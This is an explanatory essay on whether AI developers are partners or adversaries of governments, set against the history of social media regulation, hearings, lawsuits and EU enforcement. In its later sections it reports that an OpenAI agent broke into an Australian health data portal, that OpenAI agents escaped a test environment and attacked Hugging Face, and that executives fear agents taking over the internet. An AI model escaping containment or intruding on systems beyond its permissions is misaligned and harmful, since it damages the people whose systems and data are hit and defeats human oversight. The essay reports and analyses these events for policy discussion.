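# Governments and AI developers as partners or adversaries: the comparison with social media and what it means for risk oversight

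## The claim that AI developers are partners where social media companies were adversaries

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models do useful work in many fields, but some can also help attackers find security flaws, and the developers worry that a future model could help someone create a biological weapon. Since 2023, officials in several countries have built working relationships with these companies to learn about such risks.

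People who describe the relationship between governments and AI developers often compare it with the older one between governments and social media platforms (services such as Facebook that host and rank what their users post). In this account, the platforms were adversaries who played down the harm they did and fought the officials who tried to limit it, while AI developers are partners who admit the dangers of their products early and work with governments on them. The two industries overlap, however, since Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, both train frontier models.

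Three public bodies do much of the technical work on the government side. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before their public release. It does this under voluntary agreements, which IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* describes. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and is the only one of the three that works from a law written for AI.

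### The argument in four steps

The claim bundles together several statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Social media companies denied or neglected the risks of their platforms and resisted oversight.
2. AI developers recognise the risks of their products early.
3. Because they recognise the risks, they cooperate with officials.
4. Their cooperation gives governments better oversight than governments had over the platforms.

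The claim depends on why AI developers cooperate. A company might cooperate out of real concern about its product, but it might also fear a ban, want government contracts or hope to shape the rules. Cooperation for those other reasons could still give governments good oversight, but nobody should expect it to last once the fear or the contracts went away. A company can also be sincere about the dangers and still withhold its test results.

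Whether cooperation leads to oversight is probably the hardest part of the claim to check. Officials can be on excellent terms with executives and still learn little beyond what the company chooses to tell them. If social media companies also admitted problems and asked for rules, the two industries are less different, but AI developers might still be cooperating usefully.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

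Much of the argument came up on May 16, 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, also testified. Hendrix published a rush transcript the same day (*Transcript*, 2023).

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the session, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and named online predators and toxic content aimed at children as the results. He wanted lawmakers to act on AI before its risks became real.

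Most of this blame fell on Congress. Senator Dick Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to get out of the way of online platforms and give a new industry breathing space. He cited Section 230, the US legal provision that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Blumenthal did complain that many platforms had failed to act voluntarily, but the senators' account of social media described government inaction as much as company resistance.

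Altman asked for regulation in some detail. In his opening statement he suggested that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, he gave three:

- a new agency that licenses the most capable systems and can withdraw the licence;
- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control;
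- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", but Senator Chris Coons said later in the same hearing that industry had been asking Congress for data privacy rules.

It is fair to say that the industry asked for regulation, but the two companies testifying wanted different kinds. Montgomery argued for what IBM called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular high-risk uses of AI and none for the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, and on licences she said only "potentially", for some systems. She was more open to a specialised agency when Senator Cory Booker returned to the question.

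Altman's best-known line from the day, "this is not social media", also had a narrower meaning than it has since acquired, because he was comparing products. Senator Amy Klobuchar had asked him about false election information. He answered that a person working alone uses ChatGPT to produce text, which then spreads through social media or other channels, so the remedy had to be different. He was blunter about his own company's attitude elsewhere in the session, when he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

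The mood was unusually warm. Axios reported that around 60 lawmakers had dined with Altman the night before and questioned him for more than two hours. Representative Anna Eshoo afterwards called him forthcoming and found nothing menacing about him. Blumenthal closed the hearing by saying that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and end up disliking every rule proposed. He said he sensed a willingness to take part in these witnesses that was "genuine and authentic".

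Several people in the room were less comfortable. Marcus told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan was essentially to ask for trust. He listed regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain, as one danger of a new agency. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies were usually captured and preferred to let injured people sue. Senator Jon Ossoff warned Altman that senators would judge the company harshly if it did not address the risks to children well in advance.

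Axios also warned that lawmakers' welcome of Altman might not last. They had changed their tone towards Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other platform executives once the effects of social media became clearer, and Axios thought they might do the same with Altman, particularly if people in their districts lost jobs to AI. It added that the companies asking for smart regulation were all building products as fast as they could.

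### How the claim travelled

Meta is both a social media company and an AI developer. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs and formerly Britain's deputy prime minister, spoke at a 2024 conference of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The IAPP reported he was encouraged that regulators were responding more quickly to AI than they had to social media. If officials did start earlier this time, the better relationship between governments and AI developers may owe as much to them as to any candour from the companies. Clegg also cautioned, with the EU's AI Act in mind, against treating the passage of a law as a success in itself. He judged a law by its content and by whether officials applied it in a way that fitted how the technology works.

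By 2026 commentators were describing the developers' restraint as a fact. When Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and xAI agreed to give US officials early access to new models for national security testing, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) said some technology companies were "voluntarily reining themselves in". Olson still thought government oversight was the one thing AI lacked.

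The developers' own statements support the same conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough and that the industry needed shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. But OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that states should stay out of highly technical reviews and leave them to federal experts, who have the resources and security clearances to work closely with the company's teams.

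Mutual praise between the government and AI developers peaked in the summer of 2026, after two tense episodes. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and that the company responded by switching the models off for its customers. When the department lifted the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had "worked closely with Anthropic" for two weeks.

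At almost the same time, in late June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request. Altman said publicly that he did not consider this the best process, but that the government shared most of OpenAI's goals, according to Bug's *Usred sigurnosne panike u Washingtonu, OpenAI je predstavio GPT-5.6*, a Croatian trade-press report. The general release followed on July 9.

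That day Altman called the review a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes after officials tested the model and raised concerns, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 After US Scrutiny, CEO Says "Made Many Changes"*. If he was right, this is direct evidence that cooperation can change a product before its public release. But this is the company's own account, and the White House denied that the process amounted to an approval.

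Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes the same weeks less favorably, reporting threats of export controls, talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other, and companies that knew they had to keep the government happy. One person familiar with the Anthropic dispute told Axios that an agreed way of grading the severity of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) might have made the export controls unnecessary.

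### Partner and adversary as two scales

The events of summer 2026, including Anthropic's dealings with the Commerce Department in June, are hard to describe with a single label such as "partner" or "adversary". Separating two measurements removes the difficulty. Shared aims are how far the company and the government want the same outcome, and compulsion is how far the government relies on orders, licences and penalties rather than requests. Calling a company a partner usually implies shared aims and low compulsion, and calling it an adversary implies the reverse. But a government can use a lot of compulsion on a company that agrees with it, or very little on one that does not.

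Civil aviation combines shared interests with strict regulation. Airlines, aircraft makers and regulators all want planes to land safely, but they don't rely on goodwill to make that happen. A pilot who fails a medical examination loses the right to fly however much she cares about her passengers, and most pilots would defend the rule. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote in September 2026 that "hundreds, if not thousands, of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe (quoted in The Independent Singapore, *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take*). She thought AI might eventually need a similar regime, as Lee (2026) also reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.

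On these scales, the early American treatment of social media looks odd for a relationship between adversaries. If Durbin's recollection is right, the government used hardly any compulsion while the platforms were growing.

A label can also change quickly while much of the underlying relationship stays the same. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its AI, and the company sued. The June order followed, then the reconciliation, and by early September Lutnick was saying that Anthropic was "back on the right side" (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*, Axios). Yet the letter that ended the June dispute both credits the company with "close coordination" and reserves the department's right to reconsider if Anthropic breaks its commitments (Deccan Herald, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*).

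### Four tests of oversight

Neither scale measures whether a government can control a risk. For this claim, oversight means passing four tests: the government can learn of a risk, judge it independently, act on it, and impose consequences on companies that refuse to comply.

An ordinary restaurant inspection meets all four. The inspector can enter the kitchen unannounced, so she sees problems the owner might have hidden if he had known she was coming. She checks the fridge with her own thermometer instead of relying on the owner's temperature log. If the fridge is too warm, she can order a repair or close the kitchen. If the owner reopens without permission, he faces a fine or loses his licence. A friendly owner makes the inspection easier, but if she could enter only when he invited her, he could keep her out when he had something to hide.

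The same tests, including the one on information, apply to AI developers, and a relationship can do well on one and badly on another. In October 2026 Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said that the major AI firms had generally expressed "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*. He also asked them to tell governments about incidents immediately, citing an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that had broken into an Australian government health data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it for three months.

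Governments need skilled staff and money to make independent judgements. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that if Congress created ten new agencies without scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around" them. In July 2026 Axios reported that CAISI's operating budget was $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI action plan.

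In 2023, Graham compared AI to the nuclear industry, where nobody can build a power station without a licence. He wanted an AI agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. A government that can only ask a developer to delay a release is in a weaker position, even if the developer says yes.

On the test of consequences for refusal, Britain's arrangement with the developers rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that the government would consider binding rules if those arrangements stopped protecting the public. Until Parliament passes such rules, a developer that declined to hand over a model for testing would risk its relationship with the government but would not break any testing law.

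## How governments and social media companies dealt with each other

Governments tried voluntary arrangements with social media platforms several years before they tried them with AI developers. Between about 2016 and 2022, the largest platforms signed codes with governments, shared tools against terrorist content and publicly asked for regulation. The first step of the claim, that the platforms neglected their risks and resisted oversight, leaves out those years. Officials first protected the industry from lawsuits, then turned to cooperation and later to compulsion. These periods overlapped, and the United States has kept the legal protection throughout.

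### Section 230 and the early years

Two American court rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate, because moderating could increase their legal risk. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe, which did not review the newsletters it carried, was not liable for a defamatory one. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it removed offensive posts.

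Congress reversed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One part bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of something another person provided. If a user defames someone on Facebook, that person can sue the user but generally cannot sue Facebook. Another part protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Clegg (2024), in *The Future of Speech Online*, called the law perhaps the best example of internet legislation that protected free speech, though he was writing as an executive of a company that depended on it.

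Courts read Section 230 broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for false posts even though the victim had told the company about them, so knowing about harmful content created no duty to remove it. Section 230 has never protected companies from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress removed its protection for some sex-trafficking claims. It also leaves companies liable for content they create themselves, which is why lawyers now dispute whether it covers the output of AI models.

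Lawsuits are one of the main ways Americans find out what a company knew, because a judge can order it to hand over internal documents. Under Section 230, courts dismissed most suits over user posts before they reached that stage. No federal agency had the job of inspecting how platforms ranked content either, so the platforms had little oversight to resist in those years.

### Voluntary cooperation

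In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for identifying terrorist images and videos. When one company removes such a file, it adds the file's hash (a short digital fingerprint) to the database, so the companies don't have to share the file itself. The other companies compare new uploads with the stored hashes and decide under their own rules whether to remove a match. In 2017 the four companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to run this work.

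In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and stopped 1.2 million of those at upload. Some copies got through because users had edited the video in ways that changed its digital fingerprint.

Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off online services. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon signed. The companies were easier partners on this issue than the US government, which cited free speech and did not join until 2021.

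The cooperation was useful. The companies agreed on a protocol for alerting each other when someone livestreams an attack, and they used it that October after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. But governments had no right to inspect the database, so they could not tell how much lawful material it contained or how often companies ignored a match.

The EU took a similar approach to false information. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. They promised to cut off advertising money for disinformation, label political advertisements, close fake accounts and support research. Each company chose which commitments applied to it and reported on its own progress. In September 2020, the European Commission found that the companies had made some progress but applied the code unevenly. The Commission also found that it lacked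 the data and common measures to verify their reports.

A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 128 specific measures. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and in May 2023 the company (now X) withdrew from the code, which did not require signatories to stay. Since July 2025 the code has had a formal role under the EU's main platform law, and outside auditors check whether the remaining signatories keep to it.

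### What the platforms asked for and what they opposed

Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in April 2018 that the real question was what the right regulation was, not whether there should be any. When Lindsey Graham asked him to send proposals, he agreed. In March 2019 he published an article in *The Washington Post* asking for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (letting people move their data between services). Nick Clegg told the BBC that June that writing such rules was a job for democratic politicians, not private companies. AFP's *Governments must regulate social networks* (2019) reported his remarks and sceptics' suspicion that Facebook was trying to buy time.

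Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 was therefore less new than it seemed to some senators. But Altman testified less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Zuckerberg testified fourteen years after he launched Facebook, in the middle of a scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

Clegg described the changes to Section 230 that Meta supported. Platforms would explain their standards, publish regular reports and, if they were large, show that they had good systems for finding and removing illegal content. A company that could show this would keep its protection from lawsuits. Meta already had such systems, so the change would have cost it less than a rule that made it pay for harm.

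The company was less keen on other rules:

- It gave $200,000 to a campaign against a privacy measure in California, and withdrew its support in the same week that Zuckerberg testified in 2018.
- It objected to Germany's 2017 law on illegal posts, on the grounds that large fines would lead platforms to delete lawful speech and would hand legal decisions to private companies.
- NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block several state laws on children's safety online, including one that California passed in 2022.

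Some of these objections had merit. Press freedom groups also criticised the German law, and Facebook's complaint about it fits with what Clegg said two years later about who should write the rules. Still, Meta tended to support uniform rules about procedures and to oppose rules that restricted its data, exposed it to damages or varied from state to state. More recently it has backed laws that would make app stores check users' ages, which would mainly burden Apple and Google. Blumenthal complained about this kind of selective support in 2023.

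### What Facebook's own research found

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, to Congress and to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them that September.

The best-known documents concerned Instagram. In a 2019 slide for staff, Facebook researchers wrote that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already reported such issues, and that on most of the problems in the survey more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both points are fair, and the research also relied on teenagers' own reports, which cannot establish that Instagram caused the harm.

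The documents are stronger evidence about disclosure. In August 2021 Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its internal research on young people's mental health. Facebook left the studies out of its reply, and the senators read about them in a newspaper a few weeks later. Other documents described a programme that exempted celebrities and politicians from some of Facebook's normal enforcement. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had created to review its content decisions, later said the company had not been fully forthcoming about the programme.

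This changes the first step of the claim. Facebook had recognised the risk to teenagers well enough to study it but kept the results to itself. An AI developer that says publicly that its products are dangerous does more than Facebook did, but a government would still need to see the developer's internal results.

After the newspaper reports on these disclosures, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation that led to the largest of the recent lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Meta also added separate teen accounts with stronger protections, but some child safety experts and former employees dismissed these accounts as cosmetic.

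### Less access for outsiders

Outside researchers found it harder to study the platforms after 2021. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required this. An FTC official then wrote to Zuckerberg that it did not.

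Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for journalists and researchers to see which public posts were spreading. The replacement is open to approved academics and non-profit researchers but excludes most newsrooms. The European Commission opened a case over the lack of a public tool for monitoring elections in real time, and Punto Informatico's *DSA* reported at the end of November 2026 that the case was still open.

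The companies had given this access voluntarily, and in most cases they had never promised to maintain it, so they could take it away when it became embarrassing or expensive.

### Jawboning and *Murthy v. Missouri*

Officials who lack the legal power to make a company act sometimes pressure it informally, a practice called jawboning. An official might phone a platform to point out a false post about vaccines. If she adds that the company could lose its liability protection under Section 230 unless it removes the post, the call starts to look like a threat. The US Constitution allows officials to persuade companies but not to coerce them into suppressing speech, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

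In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users brought the main case about government pressure on social media companies. They alleged that officials at the White House, the FBI, the health agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In July 2023 a district judge barred many officials from contacting the platforms about such posts, and an appeals court later narrowed the ban.

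The Supreme Court overturned the ban in June 2024 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. They had to show that a platform would probably restrict their posts in future because of government pressure. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and some had restricted the plaintiffs' posts before the government contacts at issue.

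The Court did not decide whether any official had coerced a platform. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought officials had coerced Facebook. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that an official may not use threats of regulatory punishment to make companies suppress a group's views. The rule against coercion is therefore clear, but exactly how it applies to the kind of contact officials had with the platforms is unsettled.

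In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" his staff over COVID-19 posts. He added that the decisions to remove posts were Facebook's own and that he regretted not objecting more openly. Some officials saw the same contacts as cooperation on public health. Informal contacts like these leave little public record, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who is right.

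### Legal duties outside the EU's main law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and set fines of up to €50 million. Platforms also had to publish how many complaints they received. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about roughly 1,700 posts, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had made its complaint form hard to find and counted most complaints under its own rules rather than under the law. In 2019, German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting.

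The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The new order required an independent assessor and made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it left the company free to decide how much data to collect. The order covered only privacy, so it gave the FTC no authority over harm to teenagers.

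Britain proposed a broad law in 2019 but did not pass its Online Safety Act until October 2023. The act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Managers can face prosecution in some circumstances, for instance if their company withholds information from Ofcom. The first safety duties took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the government published its plan.

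Australia went further and set a minimum age. Since December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Meta had asked Parliament to wait for the results of a trial of age-checking technology. In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator reported that the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though that figure does not measure how many children opened new ones.

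### The Digital Services Act in practice

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives government more extensive powers over platforms than any of these laws, except perhaps Britain's. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach at least about a tenth of the EU's population each month. These services must assess and reduce the risks created by their design, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

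*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) sets out the stages of enforcement. The Commission asks for information, opens an investigation, issues preliminary findings and then makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid the fine by offering commitments, which then become binding. In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the same rules by classifying it as a very large search engine.

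X received the first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025 after a two-year investigation. TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash* lists three breaches: a deceptive blue checkmark, an advertising archive that was not transparent enough, and a failure to give researchers access to public data. On the checkmark, the Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally as well as to X and its parent companies. TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by promising changes.

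The public learned these details because a committee of the US House of Representatives, whose Republican majority was hostile to the law, released the decision in January 2026. The Commission had not published the decision, and told EU DisinfoLab, a research group that had requested it, that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate (Alaphilippe, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, 2026). The Commission seems to think it needs companies' goodwill even though it can fine them heavily.

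By early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings and fined three companies under the DSA, according to *Soziale Medien*, a report in the German regional newspaper inSüdthüringen. X is the only social media platform among the three, as Temu and AliExpress are online shops. AliExpress received the largest fine, €550 million, in July 2026 over unsafe and illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). Critics call the Commission too hesitant. Officials answer that their decisions must hold up in court and that they care more about improving services than imposing fines.

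The case over how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal posts shows that officials can get a company to change its product without fining it. Users had needed between 11 and 20 clicks to file a report. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission accepted Meta's commitment to cut this to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to comply. This is a real improvement, but it was slow to arrive, since the proceedings had begun two and a half years earlier, in April 2024.

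Three days later the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. Meta had named these ads as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and the Commission found that the risk had stayed much the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the findings and points to the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. If the Commission is right, Meta kept reporting the risk to its regulator without doing much to reduce it. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

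Other cases remain open. In July 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In November it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, 2026).

### The American trials over harm to minors

In the United States, most of the recent pressure on social media companies has come through the courts. Thousands of young people, school districts and states have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over harm to minors, and their lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design. In the first Los Angeles trial, the lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in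 social media addiction trial*.

On March 25, 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used both companies' services since childhood. Jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

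One verdict supports only limited conclusions. The jury was not unanimous, and the plaintiff had to prove only that the platforms were a substantial factor in her problems, which Meta blamed on her difficult home life. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

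The next individual test cases in Los Angeles ended without a verdict. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs settled or dropped several, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Snap settled the last claims in the second Los Angeles trial in November, so its chief executive did not have to testify, according to UA.News' *Snap settles teen mental health lawsuit*. Settlements compensate the people who sued, but also keep evidence and testimony out of open court.

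The states won much more. In March a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harm to children, and the penalties later reached $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal.

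In August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, a few days into a federal trial and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit how minors use its services:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram;
- a default block between midnight and 6 am;
- no notifications during school hours;
- no visible counts of likes.

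Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the money "peanuts", as Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'* reported. The sum is small for Meta, since the maximum spread over ten years comes to less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. Meta will pay $5.3 billion of that maximum only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

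The non-financial terms of Meta's settlement may matter more for oversight than the payment. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* describes an independent auditor with wide access to the company's information and a ban on misleading claims about safety features. Meta had fought the case for almost three years and admitted no wrongdoing, but it said publicly that it had "partnered with state attorneys general to set a new industry standard" (quoted in Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). State attorneys general have since begun to bring similar claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's design for children.

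### Where cooperation fell short

The platforms did cooperate with governments, so "adversary" is the wrong word for the period as a whole, though it fits some subjects better than others. Cooperation worked best on terrorist videos, which repelled advertisers and most users, and much less well on endless feeds and advertising, which brought in the revenue. How much money a fix would cost a company probably mattered more than whether the company wanted to work with officials.

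Governments' greatest weakness at first was a lack of information. Officials knew mostly what the companies chose to tell them and had trouble judging it independently. Alaphilippe noted that in the X case the Commission relied partly on evidence from European civil society groups. Such groups need access to platform data, so a company that cuts them off also makes the regulator's work harder.

Governments everywhere were late to gain the power to act. Congress never authorized a federal agency to order platforms to change their designs to protect teenagers' mental health. The states had to sue for those changes and obtained them almost five years after Haugen's documents became public.

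X is the clearest example of the test of consequences. It left the EU's disinformation code in 2023 without penalty, since the code had none for leaving. The signatories' promises included keeping open archives of political advertisements and giving researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X for failings in both areas, which it could do because the Digital Services Act had imposed legal duties in both.

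## Whether AI developers recognise the risks, and which ones

Facebook knew of a risk to teenagers and kept quiet about it, so recognising a risk can mean very little on its own. An AI developer can also say publicly that a risk exists, give something up because of it, or accept that someone outside the company has the authority to decide what happens. Statements are easy to make, so what a company gives up is better evidence of what it believes. Outside authority matters most for oversight because it still holds after the company changes its mind.

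### Public warnings

Some AI developers recognised the risks before they founded their companies. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Soon afterwards he asked governments to regulate it. According to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

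AI developers still speak bluntly about the risks. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is hard to imagine Zuckerberg telling the Senate anything comparable about Facebook in 2018.

By the summer of 2026 the warnings had also become more specific. Hassabis called the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He worried more about biological threats, and said current models were not yet good enough to pose them but might be in a couple of years.

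In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outpace people's ability to control the results. His second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but it gives a time frame, so people will be able to check it.

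Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
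- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei was also clear that "pacing" did not mean halting the training of new models.

Many people who build the models had already said something similar. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later reached 1,324, according to Willison's blog. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety (Fortune, 2026).

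The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI development. They wanted an "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The request was carefully limited, so an engineer could sign it and keep training new models without contradicting herself.

### Disagreement within the industry

Not every developer accepts the case for slowing down. ETV Bharat reported that on September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He seems to accept that a company should sometimes delay a model for safety, but wants each company to decide for itself. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' letter in July.

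Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker position than Amodei's, because withholding capabilities from the public does not address risks from internal testing, and the Hugging Face attack involved agents in a company's internal tests.

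Some developers reject the largest fears about AI. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian* reports that Frosst, whose Canadian company sells smaller models to businesses, does not believe language models will destroy humanity. When he asked the audience at a Toronto research conference who thought such models posed an existential threat, only a few people raised their hands. He thought many more would have done so in 2023.

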